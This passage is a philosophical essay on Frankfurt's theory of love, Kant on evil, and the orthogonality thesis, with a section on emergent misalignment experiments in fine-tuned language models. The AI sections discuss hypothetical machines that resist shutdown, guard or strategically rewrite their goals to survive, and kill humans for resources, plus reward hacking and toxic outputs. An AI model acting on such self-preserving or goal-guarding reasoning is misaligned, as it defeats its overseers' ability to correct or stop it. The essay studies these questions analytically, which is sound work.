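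A wholehearted person need not be good. Another review, Graham's *The Reasons of Love*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that "being dreadfully and irredeemably wicked" is compatible with love, including self-love. In a passage that appears in The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love*, Frankfurt also wrote that the function of love "is not to make people good" but to make their lives meaningful, and in that way good *for them* to live. He was not claiming that a meaningful life is admirable or benefits anyone else.

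Quinn doubts that wholeheartedness is such a good ideal, even for ordinary people. He thinks we may do better to manage our inner conflicts than to get rid of them, and that Augustine's later work owed something to the crisis of his divided will. The doubt is stronger when someone loves what is terrible. While pity held Himmler's men back, their wills were divided and, by Frankfurt's standard, in worse order than those of men who killed without reluctance. But their pity was probably the best thing about them, and it might have made some of them stop.

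### Hume's finger and the unthinkable

Frankfurt did not think that a sane person could love just anything. He returned to Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He agreed that a man with this preference makes no logical mistake and may draw valid inferences as well as anyone. But he said that we would call the man crazy and mean it literally. In Frankfurt's view, the man is not a rational creature, because his will is defective. He is prepared to make a choice that the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make under any circumstances. Frankfurt called this volitional irrationality.

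Frankfurt calls the other half of this idea the unthinkable, a term from the title of an earlier essay, "Rationality and the Unthinkable". Something unthinkable in his sense can still be conceivable, unlike a round square. We can easily describe someone who destroys the world to protect his finger, but an ordinary person would be unable to do it and would not need to deliberate. Frankfurt remarked that if a man carefully weighed the two options and decided to spare the world, something would still be wrong with him, because he had treated destroying it as a real option.

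Realists such as Parfit would say that Hume's man fails to respond to a reason that exists whether or not he cares about it. Frankfurt rejected this explanation because he did not believe that anything is important in itself. In his view, someone who loves death or suffering for its own sake has a will that is deformed from our point of view, but he has not overlooked or miscalculated anything, and no argument could correct him.

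Frankfurt listed several things that human beings cannot help caring about, including staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, keeping some contact with other people, and being free from chronic suffering and endless boredom. A sensible person may accept death or isolation for the sake of something else, but Frankfurt thought that no rational person could want them for their own sakes.

People want most of the things on this list for themselves. Gibbard's Caligula may love his own life, enjoy company and dread boredom, and still have other people's agony as his highest aim. Frankfurt could reply that we recoil from Caligula just as we recoil from the man with the finger. But people have tortured strangers throughout history, and some apparently found it easy. If an act is volitionally irrational only when no human being could bring himself to do it, then most real atrocities are not volitionally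 irrational, because people have committed them. Frankfurt could instead require only that *we* could not do it, but then somebody would have to decide who counts as one of us.

Frankfurt admitted that some conflicts have no rational solution. Other people may destroy what we love because of what they care about, and we may have no convincing reason to regard either side as irrational. He wrote that the two sides may end up having to separate or "slug it out". The zealot who burns the library could easily be such an opponent.

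### A limit on human beings or on every rational agent

Frankfurt located volitional limits in the human will, though he sometimes wrote as if they applied everywhere. He called them absolute and said that a rational person could not choose misery as a final end in any possible circumstances. But he granted that our will could conceivably have been different, and he thought we love living presumably because of natural selection. A creature with a different history might care about nothing on his list without contradicting itself.

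Whether this creature is rational depends on what we mean by "rational". If a rational being must have a will with the same basic limits as ours, the creature is irrational, but only in the sense that it is unlike us. If a rational being need only keep within the limits of its own will, the creature may be perfectly rational, and our most ordinary choices may be unthinkable to it. Frankfurt's language fits the first meaning better, since he denied that Hume's man was a rational creature. On either meaning, we could not hope to persuade the creature. Frankfurt observed that such beings would condemn an act for the very reasons that justify it to us.

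Frankfurt's position is therefore close to Street's view of the ideally coherent Caligula. Frankfurt would probably have called Caligula irrational but, like Street, he could not have pointed to a mistake in Caligula's reasoning.

Even among human beings, finding an act unthinkable is not a reliable sign of good sense. Frankfurt noticed that someone may judge an act appropriate, or even required, and then find that he cannot go through with it. This inability may keep a man from committing an atrocity he has talked himself into. But a man who grew up despising a certain caste may be just as unable to eat with one of its members, even after concluding that he should.

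Frankfurt distinguished the limits that love sets from compulsions and addictions, which hold people against their will. If the prejudiced man wishes he could get over his prejudice, we can call it only an inhibition. But if he wholeheartedly endorses his disgust, he is unable to share the meal in the same way that a decent person is unable to commit murder. We cannot prefer one inability to the other without judging the acts themselves.

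### Whether what we love should be worth loving

Susan Wolf objected in *Contours of Agency* (2002), a collection of essays on Frankfurt's work, that what we love should be worth loving. Soble notes that Frankfurt, in his reply to her, repeated that people can love what they know to be bad. Wolf's objection does not dispute this, because it is about what people should love. For example, a man may be unable to help loving a cruel regime even though it does not deserve his devotion.

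To answer the objection, Frankfurt had to show that nothing deserves or fails to deserve love apart from what somebody already cares about. Frankfurt's argument in the lectures runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so the thing must make an important difference.
3. We then have to ask what makes that difference important, and the same question arises again without end.
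4. We can stop only when we reach a difference that somebody actually cares about.

A realist can instead stop at something that matters in itself. A painkiller is important because it relieves agony, but the relief may matter regardless of any further difference it makes. Frankfurt's second step assumes that everything important is important because of its effects, which a realist denies.

Moran raises a different objection to a similar argument in Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love*. People who investigate the world have to begin with what they already believe, but they can later revise those beliefs. Likewise, people who reflect on how to live have to begin with what they already care about, but those cares may be only a starting point.

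Frankfurt allowed that we can have reason to revise what we love. We may misunderstand what we love, misunderstand ourselves, or fail to notice that two of our loves conflict. A man who loves a regime may not know about its prisons, and may stop loving it when he finds out. But Frankfurt held that once we have learned all we can about ourselves and what we love, "There is nothing else to get right." On this view, if the man already knows about the prisons, understands himself well, and loves the regime anyway, he has no further mistake to correct.

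In *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, Suikkanen regards this as a reason to reject the whole account. If a rapist loves neither his victim nor any moral ideal, Frankfurt's view implies that he has no reason not to rape her. Suikkanen says he is at least as certain that this is false as that he has hands. He considers the reply that people innately love the things on Frankfurt's list, but a rapist can love all of them without having a reason to spare a stranger.

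Frankfurt could also reply that the rapist is still wicked. Frankfurt explained moral blame as a kind of anger at somebody who deliberately injures something we love, and this anger is appropriate whatever the wrongdoer cares about. Suikkanen accepts that we can condemn the man on this account, but points out that it gives him no reason to stop.

Mark Schroeder has tried to find such reasons in people's ordinary desires. In Suikkanen's illustration, the rapist wants to know what has become of his old classmates, and one of them will be on the eight o'clock news. If committing the rape would make him miss his train home, and so miss the news, he has a reason not to commit it. Frankfurt could not use this solution, because he denied that a mere desire gives anyone a reason. It would not have helped him much anyway, because missing the news has nothing to do with why rape is wrong.

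### Frankfurt and Kant on authority

Kant and Frankfurt both thought that people are subject to inner commands they cannot cancel at will. Kant thought these commands come from reason, while Frankfurt thought they come from love and that practical reason also gets its authority from love.

Frankfurt gave two arguments against basing morality on reason. First, people respond differently to sinners than to fools, and reasoning badly is not in itself immoral. Second, if we could prove that acting immorally is irrational, accepting the proof would reveal nothing about anyone's character, because a proof leaves no room for choice, and morality would then let people "off the hook".

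These are good arguments against the view that wrongdoers have merely reasoned badly, but they do not refute Kant's account of evil, because Kant could also reject that view. His wrongdoer understands the moral law and freely ranks it below his own happiness. Understanding the law does not force him to obey it, so his choice reveals his character.

Frankfurt's better argument was that even if we knew exactly what morality commands, we would still have to decide how much to care about it, and he knew of no convincing proof that it must always come first. Kant would have thought that a person who makes his obedience depend on how much he cares has already wrongly subordinated the moral law to what he cares about. Frankfurt held that there is "no authority superior to the welcome necessities of our own nature". By Kant's standard, anyone who lived by this principle would be evil, even if he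 loved only his children, because he would do his duty only if his love allowed it.

Kant would have said that this person acts from self-love. Frankfurt thought that Kant had given self-love a bad name by confusing it with self-indulgence. *On rational self-love in Kant* reports this charge and replies that Kant made more careful distinctions than his critics suppose. In any case, Kant objected to putting any love before the moral law, whether or not that love is selfish or indulgent.

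### Whether an evil person can be autonomous

For Kant, evil people choose freely but do not act autonomously. Frankfurt thought a person's will is free when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, even if earlier causes produced both desires. A wholehearted lover may be unable to resist what he loves, but unlike an unwilling addict, he has no wish to resist, and the power that moves him is his own. The man who loves a cruel regime can be as free in this sense as a devoted nurse.

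Kantians will object that upbringing and biology determine what people love, so a person who obeys his love is still governed by something outside himself. Frankfurt thought that people take responsibility for parts of their character by identifying with them, whether or not they caused those parts. This is plausible as an account of blame, since we do not usually excuse a cruel man just because he did not make himself cruel. It is less clear that a person gives himself a law by accepting what he finds in himself, and giving oneself a law is what Kant meant by autonomy.

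Frankfurt and Kant would also disagree about whether a wholehearted evildoer is defective as an agent. On Frankfurt's account, an evildoer who is volitionally rational and understands what he loves is not defective as an agent, however much other people may hate what he does. Kant would say that he has failed to use his ability to follow his own reason. Kant also believed that the moral law has some hold on even the worst human being, so he would have doubted that anybody is as undivided in evil as Frankfurt supposed. But Kant did not prove this about every wrongdoer, and if the moral law's hold never changed what a person did, it would be very hard to detect.

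### Velleman's Kantian account of love

Velleman (1999) took the theme of his later article, *Love as a Moral Emotion*, from Frankfurt's essay "Autonomy, Necessity, and Love". He rejected the common assumption that love and morality are opposed in spirit because love favours particular people and morality is impartial. He borrowed the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that loving someone means really looking at them, with fair and realistic attention. He then compared love with Kant's respect for the moral law. The German word for this respect, *Achtung*, can also mean "attention".

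Velleman argued that Kantian respect for the law, though it seems quite unlike love for a person, is respect for an ideal rational will rather than a set of rules. Kant regarded this will as a person's true self, so respecting the law and respecting the person are the same attitude. If love resembles this attitude, it responds to a value its object already has, and Frankfurt was wrong to think that this value need only come from love.

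This comparison helps explain how a mother can love a son who is a murderer. She can value his rational will without finding anything good in what he has done with it. It does not explain so easily why she loves him more than other people's sons, who also have rational wills. It also does not rule out a man devoted to a cruel regime. A regime has no rational will, so Velleman might deny that the man's devotion is love. But the man would still want the regime to flourish for its own sake, whatever we called his attitude.

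Velleman also set aside whether love and duty ever require people to do different things, and considered only whether the two attitudes conflict. A mother who really looks at her son and values him as Velleman describes may still decide to hide him from the police.

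## The thesis that intelligence and final goals vary independently

Frankfurt granted that a creature with a different history might care about none of the things humans cannot help caring about. An artificial mind could have a stranger history than any animal's. Bostrom observed that even an alien would probably want food and avoid injury, because it would have evolved, whereas a machine need not care about either.

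Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined "with more or less any final goal". The name comes from "orthogonal", the mathematical word for lines at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, each point represents a possible agent. The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

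### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would have instrumental reasons to kill all human beings, even though it had nothing against them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies and they might try to switch it off. It would also have reasons to protect itself and to keep its goal from changing, since both would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom thought that agents with almost any final goal would have similar reasons, and he called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

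Paperclips are not bad in themselves, so the machine's final goal is not intrinsically bad. The machine resembles the spectacle-seeker who would be just as happy with a bonfire of scrap timber, except that it gives no weight to the harm it does. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, an equally intelligent machine could have any sort of final goal, including people's suffering.

Bostrom could make such a broad claim because he defined intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. By this definition, a machine that wants something worthless is no less intelligent for wanting it. If intelligence included good judgement about ends, the thesis would be false, because no highly intelligent agent could have a terrible final goal. Bostrom chose the narrower meaning because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine that falls short of a philosopher's standard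 of rationality may still be very powerful. He allowed that some moral facts may move every fully rational agent who grasps them, but a machine might reason perfectly about means and still lack the ability to grasp them.

The thesis is therefore compatible with Kant's and Parfit's view that some ends are contrary to reason. It would be easier to defend if Hume was right that reason cannot judge final ends, but it does not depend on his view. The definition also leaves open whether the thesis is true, since it might turn out that every mind capable of planning well enough also acquires decent goals.

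### Possible, easy to build, or likely

If intelligent machines with terrible goals are possible, it doesn't follow that they would be as easy to build as machines with good goals, or that somebody will probably build one. A bridge made of solid gold is possible, but it would be harder to build than a steel one, and nobody is likely to try.

Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He wrote in a note that it does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal, even for people who knew how to make the machine intelligent. He also thought that a machine that maximises paperclips would be easier to build than one with human values, because maximising paperclips is a much simpler goal. Someone could reject that claim and still accept the thesis.

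Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry for AI safety researchers, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, there could be an agent that pursues it intelligently. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself.

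Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out which plans would produce the most paperclips, and we would still eat and do research. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans and carry them out without being paid.

One might object that people who work for pay are still curious and sociable, and that a machine without these traits would make fewer discoveries. Yudkowsky answers that if curiosity leads to more paperclips, a clever paperclip maximiser will see this and investigate whatever a curious person would. This is convincing when the machine can tell in advance that an inquiry will be useful, but less so for discoveries that people made only because they were interested in something for its own sake.

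Even the strong form does not imply that engineers could easily build such a machine. There may be a simple, efficient design for a paperclip maximiser that their training methods would never produce.

### Armstrong's argument

The most detailed argument that such agents are possible comes from Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He sets aside the dispute about moral realism and asks which goals a machine could actually have. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes an agent twenty years to check. His argument then moves from ideal agents to ones that people might build:

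1. For any goal whose achievement we can measure, we can define a reward that an agent receives for achieving it.
2. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, does about as well as any agent could at obtaining whatever reward we specify. With unlimited computing power, high intelligence can therefore go with any measurable goal.
3. No computer could run AIXI. But we can imagine an agent like it whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeds, an intelligent machine with that goal is physically possible.
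4. If people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can probably give them any goal that a human being has had. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and engineers could extend the range further.
5. Suppose people can also build an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to a human-level machine with any goal they liked. This machine would ask which action best served its goal and then take that action, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal.

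Armstrong supports the fourth step by pointing out that a gunman can make a hostage work hard at almost any task without changing how intelligent the hostage is. Engineers could build both roles into one machine, with a simple component that punishes the rest of the machine whenever it neglects the paperclips. They could also build what he calls an anti-agent, whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's plans. Vengeful people already come close to this, and frustrating someone's plans is a much clearer example of a goal that is bad in itself than making paperclips is.

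The third step is the weakest. An ideal designer would find the best possible machine for a given goal, but that machine might not be very intelligent. Armstrong answers that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal for which a human society could not build an efficient machine, even with a million years, vast resources and the threat of destruction if it failed. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal efficiently itself. This is hard to believe, given the goals human societies have pursued.

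The fifth step assumes that an oracle would help anybody. Someone who thinks that any superintelligence would be moral may object that the oracle would refuse to answer a poisoner. But then only agents with approved goals could be skilled at prediction. For example, a machine that could predict a poison's effects would have to lose that ability as soon as it wanted to poison someone.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people build. All superintelligent machines might end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence, or some large categories of goals might be out of reach, which he calls incompleteness. Convergence is less plausible, because designers with bad goals would try to stop their machines from reforming, and convergence requires all of them to fail. Armstrong admits his argument is weaker against incompleteness. He claims only that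 high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of machines people could build, not that he has proved the thesis for them.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises. One is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on some reading, but argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both true.

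If intelligence is only the ability to reach a given goal, the orthogonality thesis is plausible, but it is not clear that an intelligent machine would be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they have information only about the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to consider the wider world and recognise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.

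If intelligence includes this ability to take a wider view, the machine might be dangerous, but Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worth it. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win. It seems arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think of robbing a bank but couldn't think that some things matter more than Go.

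Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover, but they would have to state and justify this relativism. They could also say that the machine might see that its goal was wrong without being motivated to change it. Müller and Cannon think this claim would need much defence, since many philosophers hold that moral insight motivates to some degree.

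### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, and that a superintelligent machine would be able to reflect on its final goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips would result, because it has not yet changed its goal. By that standard, switching is nearly always worse.

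Häggström also denied that the machine would be unable to think certain thoughts. It could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, just as people can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as accept true ones. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false, other things being equal. If the term means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine can accept that the claim is true and still kill everyone.

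This suggests that the line Müller and Cannon object to is not arbitrary. The thought about robbing a bank is about how to win, while the thought that other things matter more is about whether to care about winning. Learning about the world helps an agent work out how to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. It helps the agent decide what to care about only if there are facts about what matters and those facts can move an agent who cares only about Go. The adult who lets the child win is not such an agent, because the adult already cares about the child.

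Häggström thinks people change their goals so readily because they do not clearly know what they want. He says the human who comes closest to a paperclip maximiser's dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. The comparison is odd because many addicts hate their addiction, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser would oppose its goal.

Häggström's answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors has a more serious weakness. Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't work out that ecosystems really are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. But if abandoning a goal on reflection always proves that it was not final, then it is true by definition that no agent abandons a final goal in this way, and we would learn nothing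 about whether intelligent machines keep the goals their designers gave them.

Häggström concedes that this part of his argument is somewhat circular. He also concedes that his argument would fail if moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled the agent to obey them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

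### Dung on knowing what is right

Dung is willing to suppose that a superintelligent machine would be the best moral philosopher in the world, able to correctly say what anyone ought to do in any situation and write excellent papers on ethics. Moral reasoning is an ability, so under the orthogonality thesis it can vary independently of final goals. If the machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, its knowledge of ethics gives it no instrumental reason to want anything else. In a summary of his argument, Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so his present goal gives him a reason to keep it.

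The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other learning depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, removing a machine's responsiveness to moral considerations might damage its intelligence. Dung replies that Railton's evidence concerns moral ability, not moral motivation. But the two may be hard to separate, because being responsive to someone's pain often includes being moved by it. Railton's hypothesis, if correct, makes an amoral superintelligence less likely, though he does not claim that one is impossible.

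According to the harder objection, which combines moral realism with internalism, a machine that knew the moral truths would have some motive to follow them. Dung answers, as with human amoralists, that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, internalists could say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

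A realist may reply that the machine then lacks a kind of knowledge that ordinary people have, so it is not superintelligent. That may be a fair use of the word, but lacking this knowledge need not make the machine any worse at predicting what people will say about ethics, or at killing people. To refute Dung, the realist would have to show that a machine without genuine moral judgement would also plan or predict less well.

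Yudkowsky identifies a stronger form of internalism that does contradict the orthogonality thesis. It holds that every being that understands what is right is necessarily motivated by it. Most modern internalists make a claim only about people who sincerely use moral words, so they can accept that a paperclip maximiser understands everything about those people and is not motivated by it.

Dung also finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to obtain as much of a specified reward as it can. Engineers can use the method with very different rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have become very skilled at moving in circles to collect points indefinitely, instead of playing as the designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with just any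 reward, and whether systems trained by other methods have final goals at all.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover what is worth wanting

Realists can argue that it is strange to expect a mind to surpass us at every kind of reasoning except reasoning about what is worth pursuing. A machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus and would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody learns such things by observation alone, and if intelligence can discover them, perhaps it can also discover that agony is worth preventing and that paperclips are not worth much. Human beings provide some support for this hope, since many have reasoned their way to caring about strangers and animals even though natural selection favoured whatever helped them to reproduce.

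Dung mentions a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and would have had to leave whatever their ethical views, which weakens this evidence. Armstrong lists able scientists who behaved very badly, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither set of examples shows much about machines, since all these people had human upbringings and feelings.

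The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, because someone who makes mistakes in calculus will eventually contradict himself or build a bridge that collapses, while Gibbard's Caligula may never face a similar problem. More reasoning could make a bad outlook more coherent without making it better. Even if there are moral truths, some clever minds might never find them.

Parfit's man is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He has no ordinary fact left to learn, and more skill at planning would not obviously change what he wants. Some realists expect a more intelligent agent to give up such a silly preference. Realists may believe that great intelligence includes the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, but the example does not prove it.

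We would not necessarily be safe even if the realists were right. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement of matter for this, so the machine would replace them.

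### Intelligence that depends on values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) challenges the thesis without relying on moral realism. He argues that in living things, intelligence and values evolved together and cannot work separately. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a prediction that the berry is poisonous and a motive for rejecting it. The animal does not first form a neutral picture of its surroundings and then consult its preferences.

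Heylighen argues that an agent needs values to pick out what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more possibilities. He concludes that a machine with a single overriding goal could never work through all the obstacles to it, such as earthquakes or nesting birds.

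Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid this problem because they learn from human writing. They produce plausible continuations of a text, and what is plausible depends partly on the values of the people who wrote the training material. He argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen is probably right that an agent needs preferences about many things to navigate the world, but those preferences don't have to be good. A wolf's values make it notice the weakest deer, and a torturer's make him notice what his victim fears. A paperclip maximiser might likewise have thousands of subsidiary preferences that direct its attention to steel, electricity and people who are easy to deceive. Machines trained on human writing tend to absorb human values, which is a reason to think some goals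 are more likely than others. But this does not show that the alternatives are impossible, and human writing also records plenty of cruelty.

### Gaining by changing one's goals

Even an agent that cares only about its present goal may have a reason to change it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a paperclip maximiser that believes its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to their wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

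A machine that wants to make paperclips could serve that goal better by changing it. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of surviving to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it keeps its goal, so it can expect 100 tonnes. If it changes its goal, it is sure to survive but will make only 400 tonnes, because it will spend much of its time helping people. The machine has this reason to change only if it cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its new goal.

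Miller and his co-authors think that the pressure on a machine to change its goal depends on its surroundings. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to compromise. One with a few powerful rivals might make some changes, and one competing with many equals might replace almost all of its original goal with one that helped it survive.

Miller and colleagues use these cases to argue against what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in any given environment. (Yudkowsky uses "strong" differently.) Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such combination, there is *some* environment in which it is possible. The cases do not affect the weak thesis, which is enough for the claim that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible.

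The machine in the story also never concludes that paperclips are a poor thing to want. It gives up part of its goal because this produces more paperclips. The same kind of calculation could make its goals worse. For example, an agent might give itself a taste for costly revenge to deter attackers.

### What current language models do

Developers can change a language model's behavior by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general prompts unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

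Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither produced the effect. The second result suggests that flawed code alone is not enough to cause it, and that the code's apparent purpose matters.

Later experiments have made the effect look less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. The models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of their task performance. For models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's service, using a lower learning rate (making smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment.

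*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended on apparently minor features of the training examples. Differences in response length accounted for most of the almost immediate recovery that a few good examples seemed to produce. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly.

It is also hard to say how often an affected model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the percentage of bad answers depends on which questions the researchers ask, who or what judges the answers, and how bad an answer must be to count. A model that has simply become less competent may look misaligned. Two models with similar percentages may behave badly in different ways, and one kind of behaviour can change a lot even when the percentage is low.

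The evidence on whether more capable models behave better is mixed. Heylighen cites research suggesting that as language models improve at reasoning, they also improve at moral reasoning. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that larger models tended to develop more severe misalignment after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.67. Consistent misalignment occurred mostly in models with more than 200 billion parameters, although one of the models that Betley and colleagues found most affected was much smaller. The two findings are compatible because a model may answer moral questions well and still be easier to corrupt, just as Dung's machine could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their recommendations.

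These experiments count against the idea that absorbing human values from text guarantees good behaviour. They also show that two versions of a model can be almost equally good at a task and behave very differently elsewhere. But nasty answers don't establish that a model has a final goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, and a model that gives nasty answers in some conversations need not be working towards anything.

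Experiments on current models are much more useful for estimating which goals the next machines are likely to have, which depends on how people train them, than for testing the orthogonality thesis. Perfect behaviour by every existing model would not refute the thesis, because a possible machine need not resemble any that people have built. A badly behaved model would not prove it either, because the thesis also covers minds far more intelligent than any current model, which might lose bad goals that weaker ones keep.

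## What Kant's account implies for rational but misaligned artificial agents

Experiments on language models help people estimate which goals future machines will have, but they don't settle what kind of failure a bad goal would be. Kant had a detailed view of this for human beings, and he looked beyond them in two passages, a footnote about reason in the *Religion* and a remark about devils in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Neither passage is about machines, so applying them to artificial agents extends his view.

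### The most rational being in the world

In the footnote, Kant explained why he listed personality separately from humanity, which already includes reasoning (6:26). Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive. He argued that even if a being has reason and sees that some maxims are fit to be universal laws, it doesn't follow that this insight can determine what the being does. Even the "most rational mortal being in the world" might need objects of desire to motivate it. It might think very carefully about how to satisfy as many of its desires as possible "without ever suspecting the possibility" of a law that commands absolutely. Kant wrote that if we did not find this law within ourselves, no amount of clever argument would produce it or win us over to it.

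The footnote comes close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since both imply that skill in planning doesn't guarantee good ends. But Kant conceded less than Bostrom claims. The being in the footnote wants to satisfy its desires, and Kant didn't say that it could have more or less any final goal. He also qualified his claim that a moral motive does not follow from reason with the phrase "so far as we can see". Nobody could find gold's melting point by examining the concept of gold, and there might likewise be a connection between great intelligence and moral motivation that nobody can find by examining the concept of reason.

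Kant held that the moral law is a law of reason, so he did not think that reason, in the substantive sense, is independent of goodness. A being that never suspects there is such a law is missing something. But he allowed that intelligence can exist without goodness in two ways. A being may reason very well and have no moral incentive, and human beings, who have the incentive, may rank it below self-love.

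Computer scientists have tried to give machines the insight that Kant mentions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) translates the universal law test into a formal logic, so that an artificial agent could evaluate an action together with its purpose. Such a program might correctly report that the maxim of making false promises fails the test. A fraudster could use that report to identify schemes that depend on other people's honesty. Kant's footnote explains why the program would not be enough to make an agent good, since someone would still have to make the agent act on the result.

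The footnote is harder to reconcile with Kant's argument that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. In the *Groundwork* he claimed that every rational being has to deliberate as if it were free, and that the moral law therefore binds it. The being in the footnote deliberates, so the law should bind it too, although it has no idea that the law exists.

The two texts are consistent if this being is not free in Kant's sense. In the same footnote, Kant wrote that we learn only from the moral law that our will is independent of all other incentives and that we are accountable for what we do. A being that takes its desires as given and works out how to satisfy them has no reason to think of itself as independent of them. The reciprocity thesis concerns only free beings, so it would not apply to this one.

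This reading saves Kant from contradicting himself, but it weakens the argument of the *Groundwork*, which was supposed to apply to everyone who reasons about what to do. If some reasoners never think of themselves as free in the required sense, nobody can use the argument to show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise the moral law. Formosa, who thinks the same faculty produces hypothetical and categorical imperatives, would say that any being able to plan could also formulate a moral imperative. He could accept the footnote by adding that some beings never use this ability, but for anyone worried about what such a being might do, never using the ability is hardly different from lacking it.

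### A nation of devils

Kant thought that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of founding a state, provided that they had understanding (8:366). Each devil needs general laws to protect him but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. For example, every devil would like to rob his neighbours but is more afraid that they will rob him, so he votes for a police force even though it would also arrest him for robbery. Kant was explicit that such a constitution makes people good citizens without making them morally good.

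Formosa holds that these devils are rational amoralists who still have the predisposition to personality but have failed to develop it, so they remain responsible for what they do. Beings without the predisposition could be neither moral nor responsible. Kant's argument about the state works for both kinds of being, because it requires only that the devils can foresee consequences and have something to lose.

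### A decision tree for artificial agents

Kant's distinctions suggest two questions about an artificial agent. The terms are his, but he never arranged them this way or applied them to machines.

- Does the system set ends for itself and pursue them on principles?
  - If not, it may be dangerous, but it is not evil.
  - If so, can the moral law move it?
    - If not, it is a rational being without personality, and Kant's denial of a diabolical will gives no assurance about what it might want.
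    - If so, its most likely failure is to put some other incentive before the moral law, and not malice.

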